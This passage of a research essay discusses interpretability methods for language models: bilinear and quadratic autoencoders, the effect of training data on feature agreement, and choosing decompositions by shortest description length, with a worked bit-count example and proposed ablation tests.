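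A shortage of data may be another. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) compared autoencoders trained on smaller amounts of data with one trained on 500 million tokens, using the same number of training steps. The share of closely matching features rose from 2% with 5 million tokens to 29% with 50 million, although reconstruction was already good with 5 million. The bilinear autoencoders saw only about 8 million tokens, so more data might improve the agreement between their features.

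Researchers may be unable to find a single definitive decomposition of a model's activations, however much data they use. Dooms and Gauderis argue that overall agreement between decompositions matters more than agreement between their individual features, because any mixture of quadratic features is another quadratic feature that we can analyse in the same way. That works for comparing autoencoders, but people interpret and name individual features, and someone who sees x₁² and x₂² will interpret the model differently from someone who sees a circle and a hyperbola. Paulo and Belrose recommend treating a set of features as a useful decomposition, not as a complete list of what the model uses. We then need a way to decide which decomposition is most useful.

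### Choosing the shortest description

*From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues, 2026) proposes choosing the decomposition that gives the shortest sufficiently faithful explanation. Someone with only the explanation should be able to reconstruct what each part does, to within a chosen tolerance, and then combine the parts to get the behaviour of the whole.

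The length of an explanation is the number of bits needed to write down the parts and how they connect, plus the length of the description needed to relate those parts to concepts that a person understands. Rewriting a model into parts that take fewer bits, without changing what it computes, improves the explanation only if the reduction in bits exceeds any increase in the length of that description.

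Their example is a linear classifier with 64 inputs that identifies two animals and two colours. They charge 8 bits for each weight and 16 bits for each component or connection:

| Decomposition | Weights | Components and connections | Total bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| One large matrix | 256 | 3 | 2,096 |
| Animal and colour parts that share an intermediate result | 208 | 10 | 1,824 |
| Separate animal and colour parts | 200 | 9 | 1,744 |

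The shortest description is also the one a person would probably prefer, since it separates animals from colours. Gauderis and colleagues say that the exact number of bits assigned to each component or connection matters less than which description is shortest. But changing that number from 16 to 80 would make the totals 2,288, 2,464 and 2,320 bits, and the single matrix would then be shortest.

The effort a person needs to understand a model is harder to quantify. Gauderis and colleagues call it subjective and don't measure it. They prove that compression always improves the explanation if the code gives shorter descriptions to models that are easier to understand. That condition assumes much of what we would like to know, and the paper has no experiments that test it.

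Description length could still help in comparing the autoencoder variants, by testing whether the quadratic version's lower error justifies its extra weights. By my count of the matrices involved, the quadratic version has about 168 million weights, roughly five times the composite version's 34 million. The researchers haven't systematically compared the variants in this way. Fel and colleagues have applied description length to an image model, where blocks of directions described the activations in fewer bits than single directions did. Their measure doesn't cover how easily people understand the blocks.

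### What remains unread

Only the autoencoder's weights become readable. The language model still has its gates and softmaxes, so a feature's matrix describes a pattern in the activations but not how earlier layers produced it or what later layers do with it. In a bilinear model, the interaction matrix is part of the model's computation. As with sparse autoencoders, the features depend on the training text. Dooms and Gauderis suggest linking the features of autoencoders at different layers as future work.

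The method also loses the sign of x, as a bilinear layer without biases does. This can be convenient, since one feature can cover a direction and its opposite where a sparse autoencoder would need two, but opposite directions can have opposite meanings. In the TinyStories model, the "not-good" and "not-bad" features point in almost exactly opposite directions, and an atomic feature along that line would score both highly. Appending a constant 1 to x, as χ-nets do, would fix this, because the products would then include x itself.

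Neither study of bilinear autoencoders tests whether the language model uses the features. Bhalla and colleagues changed Llama's predictions by moving activations along curved shapes, but they found those shapes with labelled examples, not with a bilinear autoencoder. A simple test would remove the few dimensions that a composite feature representing years depends on and check whether the model gets worse at predicting years. Removing random subspaces of the same size would show how much of the damage is specific to the feature.
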